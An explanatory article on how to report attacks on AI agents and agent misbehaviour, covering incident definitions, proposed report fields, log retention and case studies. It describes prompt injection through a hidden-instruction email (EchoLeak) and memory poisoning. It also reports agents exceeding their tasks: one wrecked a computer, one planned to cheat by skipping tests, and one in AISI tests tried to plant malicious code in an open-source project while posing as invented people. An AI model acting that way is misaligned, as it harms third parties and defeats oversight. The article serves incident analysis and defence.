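# Reporting attacks on AI agents and their misbehaviour: report formats, near misses and shared maps of dangerous tools and prompts

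## What is an AI agent threat report, and what is it for?

An AI agent threat report is a structured record of one attack on an AI agent, or one case of an agent misbehaving, written so that other people can act on it. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry already have formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses, and software security has catalogues of vulnerabilities, but neither approach fits agents well. As of late 2026, no reporting standard made for agents is in general use. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) found proposals for reporting attacks on simpler AI systems and for reporting agent failures with no attacker, but no standard for security incidents involving agents.

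An AI agent is a system built on one or more AI models that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. A tool is anything the agent can call to read or act, such as a browser, a programming interface, a plug-in or an installable skill. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to the tools.

A report on an AI agent has to describe its whole trajectory, which is the ordered record of what the agent read, how it reasoned, which tools it called and what it changed. When a chatbot answers a question badly, the fault usually lies in one answer, which a reader can compare with the question. An agent fixing a bug reads files, searches the web, runs commands, reacts to errors and perhaps writes notes into its memory, and the step that does the damage may come long after the step that caused it. Pustozerova and colleagues add that agents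 combine tools, sub-agents and outside data while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. They also note that the text that misled an agent may sit only briefly in its context (everything the model can process at that moment) and be gone by the time anyone looks.

### Attack and misbehaviour

In 2025 security testers extracted sensitive user information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an agent in Microsoft's office software, without the user's knowledge. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how the testers sent an email that put malicious instructions into the agent's context. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker.

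Ezell and colleagues also mention a case with no attacker. A user gave an agent SSH access (remote command-line control) to a computer, and the agent made changes that nobody had intended and left it unusable.

The damage in two such cases may look much the same from the outside, but the investigations differ. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security from safety by who needs protection. Security work protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, while safety work protects outsiders from the AI system. A report of an attack therefore needs facts about the attacker, but a report of misbehaviour does not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a similar split. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned revision of NIST's incident-response guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly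 a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The boundary between the two is unclear. An agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user who has logged in properly. Whether that counts as a security incident depends on whom the designers decided to trust.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and flaws

Much of the vocabulary turns on whether harm has happened. The wording that later work most often borrows comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the definitions. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

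- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is the same kind of event or circumstance, except that it "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions. The attached notes define the terms broadly, so misuse counts as use, the interaction of several agents can count as an incident, and an organisation's financial losses count as harm to property. An agent that pays a company's money to the wrong supplier has therefore caused an incident, even though nobody is hurt.

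A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a person or luck. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, which is slightly awkward for anyone who wants to count or study them. The word "hazard" then covers both a bad payment that a clerk stopped and a bank password in a file the agent can read, though only the payment has a trajectory to examine.

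"Flaw" is broader than any of these. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues' *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a common reporting form after a survey of 12 existing systems, defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a safety, security or similar policy to be violated, even if no one meant harm and no harm followed. It defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term, and security professionals use the second when they discuss threats to software. *FLARE-AI* also counts a policy violation alone as an incident, which the OECD wording does not, so two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an incident took place.

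A case from ordinary office life shows how one situation moves between the terms. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, a position paper from the company Bluebear Security, describe three developers who ran coding agents with the approval step for each command switched off, in environments that held credentials for production databases. During legitimate debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a database table and everything in it, against production systems. Both times the table was a temporary one that the developer had just made and intended to rebuild. No production data was lost, and the organisation did not treat the commands as security incidents. (The case is anonymous and the underlying records are confidential, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.)

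The set-up was already a flaw, and a hazard in the OECD sense, before either command ran. The two deletions were neither incidents nor near misses, because they were part of the work. If an agent had picked a table of customer orders and the database had blocked the command, that would have been a near miss. If the database had run the command and the orders had been lost, it would have been an incident. The flaw is the same in every case, and the label depends only on which table the agent picked and whether one safeguard was present.

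### Control incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defined agent misbehaviour as a separate category of incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. The trade site ExecutiveGov explains that an executive order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

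A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" intended by the operator to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies count actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor in the model as instructed, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The Copilot email is therefore not a control incident, but the agent that wrecked the computer may have caused one, if its actions were significant enough.

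The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to causes both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments, or moves machinery it should have left alone, may cause only a control incident.

Companies had asked for something like this. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a digest of submissions to NIST, both Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal definitions do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The older definition covers threats to a system "without lawful authority" and violations of law or security policy. It may not cover an agent with valid credentials that deletes the wrong thing.

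An event is a control incident if an agent crosses a boundary, even if no harm results. Tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 show how far this departs from the OECD's approach. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents in a cybersecurity exercise took 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so these figures don't give a failure rate for products on sale. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Under the OECD wording, this attempt is a hazard, a near miss that a person stopped, but it looks like a completed control incident under the October definition because the agent had already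 gone outside its task. The agencies reserve "control near-miss" for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They leave severity scores to future work, so how large an action must be to count as "significant" remains unsettled.

Excluding adversaries harms victims. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves them dangerously exposed, and the complaint has some merit. A company that finds its records deleted cannot tell at first whether the agent acted on its own or obeyed a sentence hidden in a web page, and it needs help either way. An investigator can conclude that the agent's behaviour was "uninstructed" only after reading the trajectory, so if a report form requires that label before the evidence, people will have to guess.

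### Why a CVE entry fits poorly

Software security already has a successful way of reporting weaknesses, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed product vulnerability its own identifier so that everyone can refer to the same fault. Salomon and colleagues describe a routine in which a scanner finds the machines running the vulnerable version, the supplier releases a fix, and the security team checks that the fix worked. This routine suits some faults in agents well. CVE-2025-55284 concerned the confirmation step in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and CVE-2025-55012 concerned the permission checks in the agent panel of the Zed code editor. Both faults affected particular versions of the software and were patched.

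Other faults are harder to pin down, partly because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Salomon and colleagues argue that the same weak set-up can appear as a database change in one session, a transfer of credentials in another and an altered server in a third. A detection rule (a machine-readable pattern that flags a known danger) written for the database command DROP TABLE would catch only the first. They concede that variable symptoms are not unique to agents. Conventional software has intermittent bugs that still receive CVE numbers, so variation alone would not stop the CVE system from working.

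The location of the fault is the bigger obstacle. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that every component may perform as expected while the vulnerability arises from how the components interact. An entry organised by product and version has no field for a weakness in the whole system. In the debugging case, switching off approvals was a choice of settings, the credentials were valid, and the database executed DROP TABLE correctly, so a supplier had nothing to patch. The remedies that Salomon and colleagues suggest all limit what the agent can do: read-only access to production by default, wider rights only for as long as a task needs them, and separate authorisation before a deletion. The team then has to retest every affected configuration, because the disappearance of one suspicious command is weak evidence that the fault is fixed.

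For such cases they propose a lasting record, the "agentic posture vulnerability", which stays open until someone narrows the agent's authority, adds the missing control, accepts the risk or verifies closure. The proposal comes from a security company, and the studies they call for have not yet been done. Others would rather copy the existing CVE catalogue. The Technology Policy Institute lists a CVE-like database for AI among the requests NIST received. The two ideas can coexist. A threat report should cite the CVE number when a product is broken, but it is most useful when no number exists.

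### Warning, learning and proving

Pustozerova and colleagues say that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists policy goal first among seven ways reporting systems differ. For agents, the three most important goals are to warn others, to learn what caused the event, and to prove what happened, and these require different data.

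A warning has to reach people who run the same tool or model before the same thing happens to them. It must be sent quickly and be specific enough for a stranger to recognise the danger, but it doesn't need to include the victim's files or a full explanation of the cause. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location, but most reporting systems record only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Some flaws also affect many developers' models at once, and those who receive a report do not pass it on by default.

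Finding the causes of an incident takes far more information. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes of three kinds: system factors such as training and design, contextual factors such as a poisoned web page, and "cognitive errors", their term for failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. To test which causes mattered, an investigator needs the activity log (the stored inputs and outputs of the agent's models and other components), documentation of the system and information about the tools. Public databases seldom hold any of this, since contributions are voluntary and the useful parts are often sensitive. One example is the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought openly showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests, but the researchers also found that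 penalising such thoughts in training can teach a model to hide them.

Even full access may not be enough to establish the cause. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it.

Courts, insurers, regulators and anyone else who must decide who is responsible need proof. For them, a genuine record matters more than a complete one, because a compromised agent may alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues want the full context stored in tamper-proof form, along with the identity behind each tool call, since an agent may act with a particular user's permissions or under its own account. Eurasia Review notes that an agent's fluent explanation of its conduct is no substitute for tool logs, network records and statements from the people affected. The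 EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a compromise that an attacker plants gradually may take longer than that to discover.

The evidence that makes a report convincing in court, such as private messages, credentials and company secrets, should be left out of a warning to strangers. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate what an organisation logs from what it discloses, but they leave open how much it should disclose. Besides privacy, they are concerned that an attacker might target a system that has a duty to report just so that its secrets end up in the report.

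## Which facts should every report record?

Two research papers list the facts an investigator needs after an agent goes wrong. Ezell and colleagues, who presented their framework at a peer-reviewed conference in October 2025, started with the possible causes of an incident and worked out what evidence would reveal each one. Pustozerova and colleagues, writing in September 2026, started with attacks and the parts of an agent. The lists overlap a good deal, and neither has been tested much. Ezell and colleagues try theirs on one public case, and Pustozerova and colleagues call theirs preliminary.

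### Working back from the causes

The 2025 framework borrows its method from accident investigation. In aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System sorts causes into four levels: the organisation's processes, unsafe supervision, the conditions around the crew, and the unsafe act. Ezell and colleagues use three categories for agents.

System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include the data, feedback and learning methods used to train the model, the scaffolding, and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its system prompt. An investigator who had only the users' questions and Grok's answers would have struggled to explain why.

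Contextual factors are specific to one deployment. The task may be vague or conflict with the developer's instructions. A tool may be unavailable, fail to report errors, or give the agent far more access than the job needs. The information the agent receives may be wrong or planted. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-support agent gives good advice by looking up each person's order history. When the lookup service limits the number of requests, the agent gives generic advice instead, even though the model hasn't changed.

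"Cognitive errors" are faults in what the agent did with its inputs, and the paper sorts them by four functions. A coding agent adding card payments to a website fails at observation if it overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate. It fails at understanding if it does not grasp that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly. It fails at decision-making if it builds its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, and at action if it leaves out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues say that these are observable flaws in behaviour and that the labels do not imply a human-like mind.

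One incident usually has causes in all three categories. In a prompt injection, a web page contains malicious text, the scaffolding lets it through, and the agent obeys it. Separating these causes helps different people find repairs they can make. The developer can improve the filter, and the company using the agent can block the site. The categories sometimes overlap. The reward function, which scores an agent's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also encodes the task, so the paper lets analysts file it under whichever category suggests a useful fix.

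Investigators collect activity logs, system documentation and tool information, and different items help explain each of these causes. System prompts, scaffolding logs and change logs help with system factors. User prompts, outside material and almost all tool information help with contextual factors. The only items that help with cognitive errors are the agent's written reasoning, its responses and actions, the timestamps and other metadata, and whatever an investigator needs to run the same model again. A report that leaves out both reasoning and actions can therefore describe the agent's situation but cannot explain what the agent did. Investigators also need to check the written reasoning against the actions, since it does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

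Ezell and colleagues then separate what belongs in a report from what developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) should keep for investigators who ask:

- **Activity logs.** The report contains a redacted log, or only its harmless parts. The developer keeps the inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and location data.
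- **System documentation.** The report gives the exact version, links to public documentation, and settings such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the output). The developer keeps training details and a log of changes.
- **Tools.** The report names each tool and its version, and describes what the tool can do, what it can reach and what it collects about the user. The developer keeps the calls the agent made, the errors, the way the agent obtained access, and the state of the tool before and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

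Some evidence isn't in any log. For example, a browser agent's record may consist of screen snapshots, which will not show whether the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session, so the user has to supply that information.

### What an attack adds

Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to record 17 elements, in three groups. The first group, on the agent and its trajectory, includes the messages exchanged with the user, the reasoning, the origin of outside data, everything the agent read and wrote, and its autonomy. The second, on the agent's capabilities, includes trust boundaries, tools, actions on the operating system, the agent's identity, the delegation chain and authentication tokens. The third, on sub-components and orchestration (how several agents or models coordinate), includes the architecture, the protocols and the messages between agents.

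They describe the 2025 framework as one for non-security incidents, which is too narrow, because Ezell and colleagues discuss prompt injection throughout and chose an attack, EchoLeak, as their case study. But the older list lacks four things that someone investigating an attack would want.

Every report should record the agent's *memory reads and writes*, because an attacker can plant a false note in an agent's memory and wait for a later session to act on it. The log of the later session then shows the agent reading its own notes and no suspicious input from outside, so only a record of the earlier write reveals the attack. For data that does not change, Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number in place of a full copy. They want the full copy if no version number exists or if the agent can edit the data.

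Every report should record the delegation chain, which shows who passed each task to whom. Suppose a manager asks one agent to settle invoices, that agent passes the supplier checks to another, and the second agent calls a lookup tool. If money goes to a fraudster, the fault could lie with the manager, the data the second agent received, a malicious agent or tool, a garbled message between the agents, or the way the company set up the system. If the report records only the final payment, readers will blame whichever agent made it.

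Every report should record the agent's intended *trust boundaries*, which mark the people, components and sources it may take instructions from. For example, an agent might obey its logged-in user but treat the text of an incoming email only as data. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether an incident breached the intended boundaries or the design let the agent take instructions from too many sources.

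Every report should record the messages between agents, because a malicious instruction can spread from one agent to the next through their normal channels. Agents can also fail together, through poor coordination, conflict or collusion, even when each one seems to work properly by itself. A log of the conversation with the user contains none of this.

The list includes the authentication token an agent used for each call, which investigators need because it shows whose authority the agent was acting under. But a log of working tokens is an attractive target, because anyone who steals the tokens can use them. The log can instead hold an identifier for each token, with its permissions and expiry date. Pustozerova and colleagues recognise the conflict between tracing tokens and protecting confidential information, and leave it as an open problem.

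The 23 experts give the list some authority, but less than one might expect from their number. Each contributed within a specialism, two editorial authors put the paper together, and according to a note on the first page, authorship does not mean endorsement of every part. The checklist is well informed, but nobody has yet shown which of its 17 elements would change the outcome of an investigation.

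### Designed and actual values

Pustozerova and colleagues ask that reports record an agent's autonomy, its tools and the architecture of any multi-agent system, both as designed and as they were during the incident. A design document is a less reliable guide to what ran for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent chooses its tools while it works and an orchestrating agent chooses which sub-agents to call.

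Autonomy shows why both values matter. In the paper's example, a coding agent writes code that makes private data public. In one version, a person presses "approve" and deploys the code. In another, the user has authorised the agent to run continuously, and nobody reviews the code. The harm is the same, but only the first version involves a reviewer who missed the problem. What happened may also differ from the design, as in Bluebear Security's case, where developers had switched off their coding agents' approval step.

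An investigator can compare the two values to decide where to look next. If an agent was supposed to get approval for every payment and paid without it, a control failed or somebody bypassed it. If the agent was free to pay without approval, the control never existed, and the design has to change.

Research on Android phones found that apps often request more permissions than they use, and an agent may likewise have tools it never calls. A report should therefore record both the tools available to the agent, which show how much damage it could have done, and the calls it actually made. The calls also help investigators tell apart faults that look similar, such as whether the tool malfunctioned or the agent picked the wrong tool, passed it the wrong details, or made sensible calls in the wrong order.

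There is no agreed scale for autonomy, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to document it. Until one exists, a report can state whether anyone had to approve the harmful step, who approved it, and what that person saw on the screen. The report should also explain what the logged actions meant, because a raw log may show only that the agent clicked a certain region of a web page, not that it clicked the "approve" button. Security researchers call this the semantic gap. The log should still keep the raw event as evidence.

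### One list of fields

The table below combines the two lists and adds five fields, marked "Added", that are in neither paper. These five are my own synthesis, supported by argument but not by any trial.

| Field | Question | In the report | Only in retained logs | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system version | What exactly was running? | Version, main settings, links to public documentation | Change logs, training details, scaffolding code | Ezell and colleagues |
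| Time and session | When did each step happen? | Times of the main steps | All timestamps, session and component identifiers | Ezell and colleagues |
| Task authorised | What had the operator allowed the agent to do? | The permitted scope, in a sentence or two | Policies, contracts and test rules | Added |
| Instructions | What did the developer and user tell the agent? | Redacted extract | Complete system and user prompts | Both |
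| Outside material | What did the agent read, and where did it come from? | Source, version and a safe extract | The material as the agent received it | Both |
| Memory reads and writes | Did something from an earlier session affect this one? | The entries involved and when they were written | Full contents and every change | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Reasoning | What explanation did the agent write as it worked? | Short redacted extract or summary | Full reasoning | Both |
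| Autonomy | Who should have approved the step, and who did? | Designed and actual approval at the harmful step | Approval record for the whole task | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Tools | What could the agent call, and what did it call? | Tools available, versions, and the calls that mattered | Every call, response and error | Both |
| Operating-system actions | What did the agent change on the machine? | The important changes | Full command record | Pustozerova and colleagues |
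| Identity and access | Whose authority did the agent use? | Type of account and its permissions | Identity and token identifier for each call | Both |
| Delegation chain | Who passed the task to whom? | The chain, by role | Names, accounts and full requests | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Agents and architecture | Which agents should have taken part, and which did? | Designed and actual roles | Configuration, protocols and versions | Pustozerova and colleagues |
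| Messages between agents | Did an instruction or a mistake spread? | Summary of the relevant exchange | All messages | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Trust boundaries | Whose instructions should the agent have followed? | The boundaries relevant to the event | Full access and trust settings | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Boundary crossed | Which limit failed, and at which step? | The limit and the step, or "unknown" | The supporting entries | Added |
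| Effects | Who or what suffered harm, or could have? | Type of harm, severity, rough scale | Names, files and account details | Added |
| Containment | What stopped the event, and is any danger left? | Actions taken, when, and what remains open | Detailed response record | Added |
| Confidence | How sure is the reporter, and on what evidence? | A level for each main claim, and who holds the logs until when | The evidence itself | Added |

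The added fields partly overlap with the published lists. Someone with the full logs could work out several of the added fields, but the people who receive a report don't have those logs.

"Task authorised" is separate from the instructions because a prompt seldom states everything an agent may do. A request to "clean up the test server" does not include a company rule against deleting backups. The definition of a control incident also depends on the task's intended scope. "Boundary crossed" records which limit failed. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for the boundaries as defined, so the reader has to guess which one failed.

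The published lists cover changes to systems better than harm to people. A log may record that an agent altered 40 rows in a database but not that the rows were hospital appointments. Reports can take their categories of harm from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), which lists physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal and human-rights harm, with severity as a separate field. The list is meant for AI systems in general, but it needs little change to suit agents.

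Containment matters most in a warning. Stopping an agent does not revoke credentials it has already sent to an attacker, and a poisoned note left in its memory can cause the same problem again later. Reports have to state confidence for each claim separately, because early on a company may be certain that its records are gone but only be guessing why.

### Storage, personal data and trade secrets

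Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to include the full context over the whole trajectory, which can take up far more space than it first appears. At every step, scaffolding typically sends the model the earlier conversation again, plus the newest result. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Saving the whole context at every step would store 1,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200), or about 20 million tokens, while saving only what each step added would store 200,000. At about four characters per token, the first takes roughly 80 megabytes and the second less than one. The difference hardly matters for a single task, but a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would store about 800 gigabytes daily instead of 8, before counting any screenshots or files.

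The smaller log is accurate only if it also records what left the context. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features that clear old tool results and reasoning, or compact a long conversation, while the agent is working. An investigator who reconstructed the context by adding up all the steps would include text the model could no longer see. When components run on several machines, their clocks may be out of sync, which makes the order of events uncertain. No one knows how much activity before and after an incident a log needs to cover.

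Personal data is the harder problem. An office agent's log contains its user's requests and may include emails from people who never used the agent or agreed to have their data recorded. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with advice to save the full context in case something goes wrong.

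Restricting who can read the logs addresses the worry about casual reading, but it doesn't help a customer who is legally forbidden to let the data leave the organisation. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, by default, no employee can read retained conversations with the company's most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

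Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for public release, for reproducing an incident and for a court case. They also suggest avoiding narrative text in standard reports and using broad categories that each contain enough cases. Broad categories make companies harder to identify. Five fields with ten options each give 100,000 possible combinations, so many reports in a database of 1,000 would have a unique combination, and a competitor who knew roughly what had happened could identify the company.

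The paper acknowledges that broad categories have a drawback. A record such as "Browser agent, malicious web page, data loss" protects the victim, but it would not help another company recognise the page. The free-text description is often the most useful part of a warning, so removing it from every version of a report would be a mistake. The version for investigators and affected companies can keep it, while the public version lists only the categories.

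Trade secrets mostly concern the first few rows of the table: system prompts, scaffolding code and training methods. Ezell and colleagues suggest that after a severe incident, a developer could give investigators access to these on its own premises, or through a special interface that exposes some of the model's internals. The report would then need only the version, the settings and public documentation. System prompts are harder to leave out, because the Grok incident shows that one changed instruction can be the whole explanation. Describing the relevant instruction may be enough, and it reveals much less than publishing the full prompt.

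Companies may not file a report if they think it will expose their intellectual property. Pustozerova and colleagues say such concerns led to under-reporting in the Biological Weapons Convention. But Ezell and colleagues note that when reports are secret, regulators may be the only outsiders who see the full evidence and may lack the expertise to analyse it, and the public would have no way to find out whether the regulators analysed it well.

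### How long do the logs last?

A field marked "only in retained logs" is useless if the logs no longer exist. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the relevant articles do not list tool calls, memory writes or delegation as events to log. These articles are also part of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which amendments have postponed to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. For most agents in late 2026, log retention therefore depends on the contract with the model's developer.

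In May 2025 Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers zero data retention, meaning that the developer does not store prompts and responses after it has answered. They recommended that developers keep complete logs for a default initial period, but did not say how long it should be. They said developers should keep logs longer if an investigation needed them or if the agent did risky work such as handling money.

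Thirty days is still the usual retention period in November 2026, though the terms have become more complicated. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes ordinary inputs and outputs within 30 days. For Anthropic's strongest models, *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days.

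| Arrangement, as of November 2026 | How long the content lasts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, state of agents it hosts | Until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic, ordinary model calls | Deleted within 30 days |
| Anthropic, content flagged as a policy violation | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, sessions of agents it hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
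| Anthropic, Mythos and Fable models | At least 30 days by default |
| Zero data retention at either company | Not stored after the response, with exceptions for legal duties and some flagged content |

"Up to 30 days" and "within 30 days" are upper limits that protect the customer's privacy. They don't guarantee that the data will be kept long enough for an investigation. Anthropic's developer documentation says that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for models where retention is required. A company that discovers an attack after three weeks therefore can't assume that the developer still has the evidence.

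Anthropic introduced the minimum retention period for Mythos and Fable in June 2026 because some attacks become visible only across many requests, for instance when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Customers with strict confidentiality duties objected. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise, and an early version followed on 23 November. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys themselves. Anthropic's software scans the stored data from time to time. If it finds a problem, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversation. Anthropic also receives an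 alert but cannot open the data. Some eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with full zero retention.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated monitoring that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions and reports only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI. Customers investigate using the information in their own systems and can choose to share some of it.

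This is good for privacy, but it means only the customers can supply the facts in the table. A developer may learn that something serious happened at 20 companies without being able to read any of the trajectories, so a flaw in the model may stay unexplained until one of the customers decides to share those facts.

An agent's tools spread the evidence across more places. Anthropic's browser, command-line and memory tools run in the customer's environment, so the screenshots, files and memory contents are stored there rather than at Anthropic. OpenAI warns that data sent to outside tool servers falls under the retention policies of the companies that run them. One attack may leave traces with a developer, a deployer and two tool providers, each of which deletes them on a different date.

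Zero data retention binds only the developer, so a deployer can still keep its own logs under its own rules. Any company that gives an agent access to money or customer records should do so, and should give someone the authority to suspend routine deletion as soon as they suspect an incident. It should also keep a record of where each memory entry came from for as long as an agent can read that entry, even if it deletes other logs sooner. If an attacker plants a note in an agent's memory in March and the agent acts on it in June, a 30-day log will no longer contain the record of the note being written.

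### Which fields should be mandatory?

Pustozerova and colleagues do not settle which fields a report must contain, and they worry that too much administration will itself cause failures. Describing orchestration protocols is a low priority for someone dealing with a live attack.

A long list of mandatory fields would also shut out many of the people who notice problems first. Ezell and colleagues expect reports from users, security testers and companies that build on someone else's model. These people often cannot see the system prompt or the agent's reasoning. If a form requires this information, they will invent an answer or give up.

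Making everything optional also has a drawback. Agarwal and Nene compared two of the best-known public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and found that neither had a field for the version of the AI application, the severity of the incident or its cause. Without a version field, nobody can search those databases for every incident involving one faulty version, even if the original reporters knew which version was involved.

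A reasonable compromise is to require every report to give the version, the time, the authorised task, the tools used, the boundary crossed, the effects, the containment and the reporter's confidence. Reporters must be able to answer "unknown" to any of these, particularly on the first day. Other fields would be mandatory only where they apply. For example, a report would need a memory entry only if the agent has lasting memory, and entries on delegation and messages between agents only if more than one agent was involved. Reporters could leave prompts, outside material and reasoning for the investigation, as long as someone preserves them.

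A careless reporter can enter "unknown" instead of looking for the answer. Developers can fill in some of the missing fields. For example, a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation identifier, which the company can use to find the matching logs and metadata. Under zero retention, the identifier may not match any stored data, and the deployer then has to fill in the fields from its own records.

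## What does a completed report look like?

The fields in the combined table come from papers and reasoning, so they need to be tested on real events. Two cases have enough public information for this. The first is EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an email with hidden instructions. The second is the July 2026 tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

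### An attack and a near miss

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability that let an attacker extract confidential data through Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. The user did not have to do anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues used public information to sort the causes of the attack on Copilot. Copilot's scaffolding did not catch the malicious email coming in or the confidential data going out. Copilot could also read the inbox that held the email. The model may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the difference and followed the commands anyway. These two failures would need different repairs, but the public advisories don't include the information needed to tell which one occurred.

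The second case began as a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to complete a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block misuse, to measure the most the models could do.

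Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. A Mythos 5 agent proposed the malicious code as a change to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent invented people to vouch for the change, but the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, rejected it.

The attack was narrowly averted. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a university student had warned the maintainer about the code. He did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts contradicted him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduces on his blog a diagram from AISI's longer technical report, which shows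 that the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm but says that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

### The two records side by side

The table below uses only public facts. In the EchoLeak column, "blank" means that the case study by Ezell and colleagues omits the fact, though Microsoft or Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, may have published it elsewhere. In the AISI column, it means that the fact is missing from the institute's summary and from SC Media's and Willison's accounts of its technical report. The AISI column shows what was public in August 2026, a few weeks after the event.

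| Field | EchoLeak | AISI's July 2026 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system version | Microsoft 365 Copilot. Blank: model, version, settings | Mythos 5 in nine runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one, with cyber classifiers off. Blank: other settings |
| Time and session | 2025. Blank: dates and steps | 25 to 28 July. The timeline of the worst sequence covers 34.5 hours |
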